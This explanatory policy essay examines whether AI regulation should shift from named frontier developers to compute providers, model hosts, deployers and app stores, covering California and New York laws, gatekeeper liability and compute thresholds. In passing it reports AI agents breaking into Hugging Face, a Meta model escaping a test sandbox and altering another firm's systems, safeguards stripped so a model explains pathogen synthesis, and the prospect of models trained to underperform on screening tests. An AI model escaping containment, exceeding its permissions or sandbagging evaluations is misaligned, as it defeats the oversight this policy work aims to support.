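# Regulating deployers, model hosts and compute providers when AI developers become too many to name

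## The AI supply chain and the idea of regulating intermediaries

An AI model passes through several organisations before anyone uses it. One firm owns the computers used for training, and another trains the model. Others may store the finished files, alter them or build products on them, and customers often get those products through an app store or pay for them through a payment company. Laws for the most powerful models mostly bind only the *developer*, which trains a model and decides whether and how to release it. A *named-developer regime* is a set of rules that binds a short list of developers, picked out by training compute, revenue or official designation.

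A regime of that kind works only if someone can list the organisations it covers. If so many organisations could train or alter dangerous models that nobody could name them all, regulators would have to regulate others instead. The usual candidates are *intermediaries*, firms between the developer and the user whose service one or both of them need. A *fallback regime* is a set of rules that puts duties on intermediaries because the developers have become too many to name. Legislatures have long used banks, auditors and employers in a similar way, and legal scholars have worked out when doing so makes sense.

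### One model, from rented chips to a user

Suppose a company of thirty people wants to train an advanced language model and give it away. Training the model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the company owns none, so it goes to a *compute provider*, a firm that rents out chips for training or running models. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the providers most developers use.

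A compute provider charges by use, so it keeps exact measurements of chip-hours, electricity and arithmetic operations. The total number of operations used to train a model is its *training compute*, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The provider's staff can tell from these measurements that a large job is running and roughly how large it is, but not what it is for. A *know-your-customer (KYC) duty*, borrowed from banking, would require the provider to verify who the customer is and to record or report certain activity. To learn more, staff would have to inspect the customer's code and data, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that close tracking could expose trade secrets. Stopping a customer is much easier, since a provider can cut off access in real time, as a bank can freeze an account.

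The developer sees more during training than anyone else will later. Its staff choose the data, test what the model can do and set the terms of release. They could keep the model closed by holding its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) on servers they control and answering users' requests from there. A closed developer can watch how people use the model and shut out those who abuse it. The thirty-person company instead publishes an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, describes the effect as an unbundling of control, in which powers that a closed developer holds together are split among several parties.

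The company uploads the weights to a *model host*, a platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai that stores models and lets others download them or run them in a browser. The host sees the uploading account, the files and any description the company chose to write. According to Buytaert, the host controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on the files and which access restrictions it offers or enforces. It can take the page down, but neither it nor the developer can control copies that people have already downloaded.

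A few weeks later a *downstream modifier*, someone who changes an existing model and may release the result, trains it further on a small set of examples. The modifier might be improving its Portuguese or removing its refusals to answer dangerous questions. The original developer may never hear of it. If the modifier rents chips, the compute provider sees a job far smaller than the original training run. If the modifier uploads the result, the host sees a new set of files.

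The next organisation in the chain is the *deployer*, which puts the model to use in a product, service or internal process. Here it builds an app that answers customers' emails. The deployer decides which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system logs. In Buytaert's example of a coding agent, the model can write a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions people have set. The deployer can read users' requests and the model's replies if it keeps them. It also needs chips to run the model, so a compute provider may enter the chain a second time.

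An AI app reaches its customers through *distribution channels*, the app stores, search engines, advertising networks and payment firms that bring AI products to the public or help their makers earn money. Their staff see a listing or a merchant account, complaints, and payments. They often don't know which model the app uses, but they can delist the app or stop its payments.

The user is at the end of the chain and is the only one who knows what the output is for. A user with suitable hardware can shorten the chain by downloading the weights from the host and running them at home, without a deployer or app store. A chain can also be short because one company fills most of the roles in it. Google rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and sells products built on them, which is why Curl and Rozenshtein advise lawmakers to regulate the role an organisation plays, whichever company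 fills it. A *chokepoint* is a stage where few firms handle much of the activity and could refuse or report it.

### How current laws pick out developers

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, applies two numerical tests (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). One defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to perform that many, and thirty thousand such chips would need a little over three months. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a *frontier developer*.

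The other test is revenue. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a *large frontier developer*. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

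This scheme does not clearly cover people who modify existing models. The 10^26 figure includes computing power used for the original training run and for any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. On the natural reading, a person who trains another company's enormous model for a few more days is not a frontier developer.

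New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, now uses the same two tests. The original version instead covered developers whose computing bills had passed $100 million overall and $5 million for at least one frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. It also puts the idea of a list into practice by barring large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must name the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contact people, and the listed companies share the cost of running the scheme.

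These requirements do not apply to intermediaries. In New York, a company that only uses, deploys, licenses, hosts or builds on other people's models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act uses both a compute threshold and official judgement to identify general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose this risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Its developer (the Act's word is "provider") then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and may argue that the model poses no such risk even though it exceeds the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its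 criteria include the model's capabilities and how many businesses and people use it. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk. Deployers of high-risk systems have duties under other parts of the Act.

The three laws use different numbers, but all rest on the assumption that the developers who matter are few and that a regulator can identify them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes California's definitions as a way to target a "select set of developers". Such definitions are attractive partly for practical reasons, since a developer knows its compute budget before training starts and its revenue when the year closes, whereas nobody knows a model's dangers until someone has tested it.

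The assumption can fail in two ways. A dangerous model might take less compute or money to develop than the thresholds specify, so its developer would break no rule and appear on no list. Or a developer might exceed every threshold but stay anonymous or work from a country where the regulator has no power, so the law would apply but the regulator couldn't enforce it. Lower thresholds would cover more small developers, but they would also make the list longer and wouldn't help with anonymous developers.

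California's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. The statute also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The review has no *signpost*, a planner's term for an observable event or measurement agreed in advance as a sign that a plan's assumption is failing. The department can therefore propose a better threshold every year without anyone having decided what would show that thresholds no longer work.

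### Gatekeeper liability

The standard analysis of third-party enforcement comes from corporate law. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on parties who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. He called one form of this *gatekeeper liability*, which applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, and set four conditions for it.

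1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can in practice impose on wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to prevent it unprompted.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Banks are a familiar example of regulated intermediaries. Money launderers may hide, work from abroad or own nothing in their own names that a court could seize, so the threat of prosecution deters too few of them. But launderers need accounts, which banks can refuse to open, and banks already record who pays whom, which helps them screen customers. Because banks earn fees on launderers' deposits and bear little of the harm, they have little motive to turn launderers away, so the law gives them a stronger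 one. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation sums up the rationale as cheap deterrence and cites the $85 million fine on HSBC for poor monitoring of money laundering and terrorist financing.

Huang states the incentive condition differently from Kraakman, requiring that gatekeepers already have some reason of their own to keep watch. The two versions are closer than they look, because liability is unnecessary where a firm's own interest is enough to make it keep watch and very expensive where the firm has a strong interest in not doing so.

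Reliability and low cost are harder to secure. Boatright (2007), in lecture slides on financial intermediaries, treats them together, describing gatekeepers who can be brought to "deter reliably at low cost". If one bank starts screening more strictly than its neighbour, launderers move to the neighbour. The neighbour, now with more criminals among its customers, tightens its own checks, and in Huang's analysis both can end up screening more than is good for society. Some banks have left Caribbean countries to avoid the risk. Innocent people who look risky lose their accounts, and neither the bank nor the state bears that loss. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, adds that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor, and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing.

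A gatekeeper's incentives also depend on whether the law requires it to refuse wrongdoers or to report them. Huang finds that when the state catches fewer wrongdoers but punishes each more harshly, a gatekeeper with a duty to refuse them has less reason to take care, because its own lapses are also discovered less often. A gatekeeper with a duty to report them could have more reason to take care or less. The finding about refusal is awkward for a fallback regime, because regulators would adopt one when they could no longer find the developers, and an intermediary's failures to refuse those developers would then tend to stay hidden too.

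For AI, the reliability condition depends on how much of the risky activity has to pass through a given firm and how much can go around it. The cost condition depends largely on whether firms can recognize a suspicious model. A bank's compliance staff know roughly what a suspicious transfer looks like, but it is much less clear that anyone at a cloud company or a model host knows what to look for in a model. Refusing to host a model also raises questions of free expression that closing a bank account does not, because the host is declining to publish something. *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) argued that traditional ideas of gatekeeping fit the internet badly because gatekeepers there mainly control the flow of information.

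### Where along the chain a duty should fall

A legislature can use Kraakman's conditions to judge whether a particular firm would make a good gatekeeper, but they are less useful for choosing between several candidates in the same supply chain. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI chain into seven stages, with no separate stage for model hosts: chip makers, cloud compute providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, "complementary and enabling platforms" such as online marketplaces and social networks, and end users. Two of the primer's design principles apply directly to intermediaries.

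Interventions become less precise the further upstream they are. A limit on chips constrains medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work, because the chip seller can't tell them apart. Upstream controls therefore suit harms that a regulator can recognise without knowing the circumstances, and Curl and Rozenshtein concede that such harms are rare. Child sexual abuse imagery is one example. Detailed knowledge of virology is a harder case, because it could help with a vaccine or a weapon, depending on who is asking and why. Deployers and platforms can draw that distinction more often, but only by monitoring individual uses, which many lack the resources or motive to do.

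The other principle, from tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs), is that responsibility should go to the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. For a model's unpredictable errors, Curl and Rozenshtein point to developers and deployers, who can build safeguards around the model. For deliberate misuse, they lean towards the user. They admit that people will disagree about particular cases. If a chatbot gives plausible but false medical advice, for example, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the reader could have checked it.

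The two principles can conflict, depending on whose losses one counts. A compute provider can switch off a customer in seconds and at almost no expense to itself, which makes it look like the cheapest avoider. But if it switches off a hospital's research project by mistake, the hospital bears the loss. A fair assessment has to include the harm from mistaken refusals, which are likely to be most common where the firm knows least about what its customer is doing.

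A market with many developers still strengthens the case for regulating upstream. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that when an industry is fragmented, direct regulation may be impractical, and policymakers turn to upstream chokepoints or liability, neither of which requires them to supervise every firm. They also warn that in markets that are easy to enter, rules that bind only the established firms may just move the activity to less scrupulous ones.

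| Chokepoint | What it holds | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Chips, and the accounts of those who rent them | Who pays, and how many chip-hours and operations a job uses; normally not the job's purpose | Verify identity, report large jobs, cut off access at once |
| Model host | Model files and their public pages | The uploading account, the files and their description; not what people do with downloaded copies | Check files, display a model's origin, restrict or remove downloads; it cannot recall copies |
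| Deployer | The product, its user accounts and its links to data and tools | Requests and replies, if it keeps them; often little about how the model was trained | Limit permissions, require human approval, block a user, change models |
| Distribution channel | Access to customers or to payment | Listings, merchants, complaints and payments; often not which model a product uses | Delist a product, refuse its advertising, stop its payments |

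## How many developers there are, and when a list stops working

A fallback regime has drawbacks, such as cautious firms turning away innocent customers, so a legislature should want evidence that developers have become too many to name before adopting one. The number can grow in three ways. More organisations may train large models from scratch. Better methods may let small organisations reproduce what only the largest could do a year or two earlier. And people may download a model that someone else trained, alter it and publish the result. The available counts show about a dozen organisations that have trained very large models, and hundreds of thousands of altered models. There is no comparable count of the small organisations that might catch up with last year's best models, so their number has to be estimated by calculation.

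### Organisations that train large models from scratch

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, lists the publicly disclosed models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the European threshold. The list has 33 models from twelve developers, and the newest model is from mid-2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The other developers include xAI, Meta, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch marks the estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

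Outsiders need a lot of guesswork to compile such a list. Epoch's staff went through recent releases from seven companies known to own enough hardware, then searched leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for less familiar names. Where a developer gave no details, they often inferred training compute from the model's test scores. When they tried this on models whose compute they already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 against a true figure of 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly puts the model above the European threshold. Epoch names 22 more models that it thinks fall below 10^25 but can't rule out. The count of developers is probably more reliable than the count of models, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to be on the list.

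Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Their starting point is the April 2025 total of about 30 models above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148).

Kumar and Manning start with the total computing power used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after, to training models that developers release. They divide this amount among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of training compute. The result also depends on the largest model's share of a year's training compute. At most two organisations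 can train at that scale if the share is half, and at most twenty if it is a twentieth. Because Kumar and Manning expect more organisations to enter the field, they adjust this share, so growth in the number of developers is partly an input to the forecast.

The forecast is also for the number of models, while a regulator needs to know the number of developers. The twelve developers Epoch counted made nearly three models each. At that rate, 165 models would mean about 60 developers, but there would still be twelve if the same firms released more models. A list of 60 would be inconvenient, but bank supervisors keep much longer ones.

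Epoch's list stops in mid-2025, so the forecast can only be checked indirectly after that, and the evidence mostly suggests slower growth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and finds the strongest systems increasingly concentrated in a few organisations. Notable models are a broader category than models above 10^25 FLOP, so the two trends could diverge. Spending has grown about as fast as assumed in the forecast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But Anthropic seems to have spent much less of that money than outsiders assumed on very large training runs for the models it released.

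### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply to the post notes that Kaplan wrote only "most", so the company's largest models could have used more than 10^26 operations.

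A single training run above 10^26 operations is enough to bring Anthropic under California's law, but some of the law's duties apply model by model. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified *frontier model*. A Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations does not count as one, however capable it is. A more efficient rival that never did a training run above the threshold would have no duties under the law, even if it matched Anthropic's capabilities and revenue.

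IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion the same day. He said that a 10^26 FLOPs threshold could miss capable models if used on its own, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into the platform, outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than most requests companies make about their own regulation.

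The disclosure is also relevant to whether outsiders can verify a compute test, a question the California Department of Technology has to consider in its annual review. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. If well-informed outsiders overestimated it for one of the most closely watched companies, they could just as easily underestimate it for an obscure one.

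### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold is a stand-in for capability, and the relation between the two changes as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the change by combining many tests into one numerical scale, which allowed them to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it needs

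10^26 / 6^t

operations. The table also gives a slower rate, because the sixfold figure may not apply to everyone.

| Years from now | Operations needed, if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Operations needed, if it improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

If the compute requirement falls sixfold a year, it drops below the European threshold after about 15 months. California would gain only the same 15 months by adopting Anthropic's proposal and cutting its threshold to a tenth. After two years, a developer would need about 220 chip-years instead of nearly 8,000, assuming the chip speed used earlier for California's threshold. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to divide the threshold by six every year, and each cut would bring in more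 developers whose models pose no unusual danger.

Caution is needed about small developers because many improvements work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A small organisation that copied the technique would gain little. Some of the best methods are also trade secrets. For both reasons, the compute needed to reach an old capability probably falls more slowly for newcomers than for leading companies, though even at a threefold rate the European threshold would stop covering that capability after 25 months.

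Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so the list would stay short. But the threshold would rise as the largest runs grow, while the compute needed for any given capability falls. A model that justified close supervision in 2026 could therefore fall outside the law by 2028 even though it was just as dangerous.

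Revenue is a better guide to the largest companies. California and New York set the threshold for a large frontier developer at $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's compute bill for one quarter is about twenty times that. Companies of that size can't easily hide, because they publish accounts or raise money from investors who ask for them. But under the current statutes, revenue matters only for developers that have already passed the compute test. A legislature could fix this by covering any company that trains general-purpose models and has enough revenue, regardless of how much compute it uses. That rule would still miss a laboratory that is funded by investors or a government and gives its models away.

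In November 2026 a report commissioned by California's governor recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Covering every company would remove the need to decide which ones the rules apply to. Regulators would still have to find the companies to inspect them, which is the harder problem when the developer is small, anonymous or abroad.

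### People who modify open-weight models

If everyone who published an altered model counted as a developer, a list of developers would already be unworkable. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories by August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, or about 75,000 more a month, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's mid-year report. Altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone numbered 151,448, and 180 to 210 more appeared each day, according to the platform's findings as quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000. The total depends heavily on what one counts as a derivative and where one looks.

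Most of these repositories do not matter to a safety regulator. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times. According to theCUBE Research, among repositories that state a model's size, models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads. Many derivatives involve no new training. Hugging Face counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on ordinary computers. These conversions leave a model's abilities largely unchanged. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a layer of organisations that compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models for users.

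The most popular 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, but with 2.96 million repositories in total, a list of that 1.5% would still have about 44,000 entries. Popularity is also a poor guide to danger, because someone planning an attack needs to download a model only once.

The number of *base* models behind the dangerous derivatives is much smaller. In almost every month of 2026, the largest new open-weight model came from a Chinese developer. The AI Wire names six such developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were built on Chinese models. A regulator worried about altered versions of very capable models could therefore name nearly all the organisations that trained the originals. That helps if the original developer can build in safeguards that survive retraining, or can decide not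 to publish. Once the weights are published, however, a list of base developers does not identify who removed the safeguards. The most important companies on the list are also outside American and European jurisdiction.

### Why the answer depends on the level of capability

Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The lag in other fields may be longer or shorter. Even so, the figure helps explain how there can be too many developers to name at one level of capability but few enough to name easily at a higher one.

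Suppose that in January only three companies have models that can break into well-defended computer systems, and all three keep the weights private. A law that lists those three covers everyone who has the capability. By August, if the lag holds, a fourth developer has published the weights of a model that can do the same. A list of four would name every organisation that has trained such a model, but anyone can now download one, and some of the people who do will retrain it. The three companies have meanwhile moved on to stronger models, and a list of three covers everyone who has those.

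Whether regulators should worry about the August model depends on whether danger comes from a fixed level of capability or from an attacker's capability relative to everyone else's. If relative capability is what matters, a seven-month-old hacking model does limited harm, because defenders have used newer models to find and fix the weaknesses it would exploit. Rules for the leading companies would then be enough, and the many other developers could go largely unsupervised.

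That argument is fairly strong for software, provided defenders can use the newer models. The AI Wire reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack code from the 2026 break-in, leading closed models refused on safety grounds, and the team finished the job with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. Vaccines and hospital capacity do not improve every seven months, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would remain about as dangerous two years later, when many more people could train or download one. A regulator who accepts both points would keep the list for the strongest models and look for another way to cover older models that could help people make biological weapons.

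### Signposts for changing regimes

Legislators could decide what would count as the list failing without having to decide now when it will fail. James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for such cases called *assumption-based planning*, originally for the US Army. Planners write down their plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both *load-bearing*, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and *vulnerable*, meaning they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. For each of these, they choose signposts to watch, *shaping actions* to keep the assumption true and *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure.

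A named-developer regime depends on the regulator being able to identify and reach every organisation that can produce a model above some level of danger. To check whether it still can, the regulator first has to fix that level (the "reference level"), for example at the abilities of the first model that government testers judged capable of helping with a catastrophic attack. The regulator could then track five signposts. Their trigger figures are illustrative, and setting real ones would take judgement.

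1. *The number of organisations with a model at the reference level.* A trigger might be thirty organisations, or three that the regulator has no means of reaching. Epoch AI publishes capability scores together with each model's maker, country and accessibility. The scores measure general ability, which may not track the danger in question, and they leave out models that companies keep to themselves.
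2. *The smallest training run that has reached the reference level.* A trigger might be a tenth of the legal threshold. Epoch's model database is the obvious source, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* acknowledges that its coverage depends on what developers make public. There is also a circularity to avoid. Where Epoch inferred a model's compute from its test scores, nobody can use that figure to show how much compute the scores required. Only disclosed figures will do, and developers seldom disclose them.
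3. *The lag between closed and open-weight models in a dangerous field.* A trigger might be three months, against the six or seven that Epoch found for cyber capabilities. This measure could mislead if closed developers began to withhold their best models, since the published lag would then shrink while the real one stayed the same or grew.
4. *The number of separate accounts that publish retrained versions of open-weight models at the reference level.* A few hundred might be the trigger. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already collects authors, downloads and tags through Hugging Face's public interface, as its methodological note *Hugging Face* explains. One person can open many accounts, uploaders write their own tags, and private modifications never appear.
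5. *The share of serious incidents that involve a model from an unlisted developer.* One in five over a year might be enough. California already collects incident reports from frontier developers, but those are the developers it has listed, so the state would need reports from victims and cybersecurity agencies too. This signpost is the hardest to dispute, and it gives its warning only after people have been harmed.

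None of these signposts would justify a new regime on its own. The case would be much stronger if two signposts with different data sources, such as the lag and the incident share, passed their triggers, because the same reporting error is unlikely to affect both. But a regulator that had set the second trigger at the legal threshold itself would have had to act on Anthropic's disclosure, if the Claude models below 10^26 operations reached the reference level.

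California's annual review of its definitions would be a natural time to check the signposts, but a yearly check is slow. In a year, the compute needed for a given capability may fall sixfold, and a cyber capability may go from one company's servers to a public download in seven months. The data for the first four signposts could support a quarterly check at little cost.

The triggers also have to allow for the time it takes to build a new regime. If lawmakers needed two years to pass a law and get intermediaries ready to comply, a trigger set at the moment of failure would come two years too late. Lawmakers could set the triggers lower and accept more false alarms. Or they could take hedging actions, such as having compute providers and model hosts agree now on what records to keep and whom to call, leaving less to do when a signpost passed its trigger.

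## The case for keeping the duties on developers

Having too many developers to name is not in itself a reason to regulate someone else. Drug regulators have no list of everyone who might invent a medicine, but the law forbids the sale of any new medicine that has not passed review, so inventors come to the regulator. Supporters of developer duties want AI law to work in much the same way. Instead of naming developers, a legislature could require anyone who is about to release a sufficiently dangerous model to have it tested.

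### Why control has to come before release

The argument is that developers, unlike intermediaries, control training data, testing and release. A compute provider or model host can refuse to deal with a developer, but neither can make the model safer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) adds that the organisations that train the original models generally have the resources to reduce risks effectively.

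The other premise is that nobody can undo the release of open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this as one reason open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones in a July 2026 statement on the company's website. His other reasons were that safeguards are hard to apply to open-weight models and that their use is hard to monitor.

Meta's Muse Spark models illustrate the difference between closed and open-weight models. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) recounts that version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, almost four weeks after releasing the model to the public. Because Meta held the weights, it could still have changed the model or switched it off. Meta plans to publish the weights of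 version 1.2, and if a serious flaw were found four weeks after publication, it could do very little about it.

If both premises hold, the last reliable opportunity for control comes before the developer publishes the weights. This is true whether ten organisations train such models or ten thousand, although testing becomes more expensive as the number grows.

Controlling models before release matters most for biological weapons, against which Amodei expects a defence to take years even in the best case. It matters less for software flaws that defenders can patch, and for closed models, whose developers can still act after release. American practice in 2026 nearly reversed these priorities. According to MacCarthy, the federal government's voluntary review of new models apparently left out open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

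### A test in place of a list

Under a *capability-based trigger*, duties apply once a model can do specified dangerous things, whoever trained it and however much compute they used. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an August 2026 proposal, would make access to the American market depend on passing similar tests. Regulators could also take a model off the market if later testing revealed a flaw that the first round missed.

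On December 8, 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a law requiring testing of the most advanced models. Six leading AI companies had agreed to voluntary standards in September, but Smith argued that self-regulation seldom keeps the public's trust as a technology becomes more dangerous, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

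Nobody knows whether a model is capable enough to need testing until someone has tested it, so a workable scheme would probably need a simple screening step before the full examination. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would serve that purpose. According to Quartz (2026), models above it would need independent evaluation, and the government could block dangerous releases. Compute thresholds go out of date, however, and the alternative is a short set of standard tests that developers run themselves. A developer whose model scored below a set level would file the result and release the model.

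Williams and colleagues suggest that any such criterion should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not too broad. A capability screen is probably a better proxy for risk than compute, but it may be easier to game. A developer could train a model to do badly on the screening questions, or test it without the search engines and other software that users will later connect to it. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques for improving a finished model raised its benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A screen therefore has to leave a margin for improvements that other people will make. Otherwise a model that passed could be well above the threshold within months, even if its developer made no further changes.

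It is also unclear what passing a test should mean for an open-weight model. MacCarthy notes that people can sometimes strip out a model's safeguards in minutes. He describes a case in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is a fair point, but a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests still reveals little about what an attacker could do with a copy that no longer refuses.

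The obvious remedy is for testers to remove the safeguards themselves and measure the capabilities that remain. A closed model with dangerous knowledge could then pass if its developer guarded access well enough, but an open-weight model with the same knowledge would have to fail. The test would therefore limit how capable open-weight models could be. Research on modular training may offer a way around this limit, but Amodei describes it only as promising.

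A uniform test would therefore burden open developers more than closed ones, and Anthropic sells closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, say scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. Amodei answers that testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous. The exemption for weaker models also protects most small developers for now, but it will protect fewer each year if the threshold stays at a fixed level of danger.

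### Who would run the tests, and who would pay

Just Security lists several candidates to run the tests. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. A bill called the Great American AI Act would instead have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) oversee a network of vetted auditors. Smith wants Congress to give an executive agency authority like the Food and Drug Administration's over medicines. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also wants government to have the final say over standards and their enforcement.

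The subject matter favours a large role for government. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) argued that this kind of testing needs national security expertise that only CAISI, its British counterpart and the agencies they work with have. Few private auditors know which details of a weapons programme are difficult, and governments have good reasons not to tell them.

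Just Security leaves open who would pay for testing. Fees from member firms largely fund FINRA, and the Food and Drug Administration charges companies that submit new drugs. Fees suit companies with revenue, but a group of eight people who plan to give a model away has none, and a large bill would discourage them from coming forward. It would make more sense to test small developers' models for free and fund the tests through taxes or a levy on the largest companies. That would also keep auditors from depending on money from the developers they examine, a weakness described in the literature on gatekeepers.

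Staff may be scarcer than money. If sixty developers each released two covered models a year, testers would have to complete more than two full examinations a week. Smith has urged the government to hire more AI safety experts. Williams and colleagues warn of a shortage of experts in *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. As more organisations have to produce safety cases, regulators will have less time to read each one, and developers may prepare them less carefully.

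### When a modifier becomes a developer

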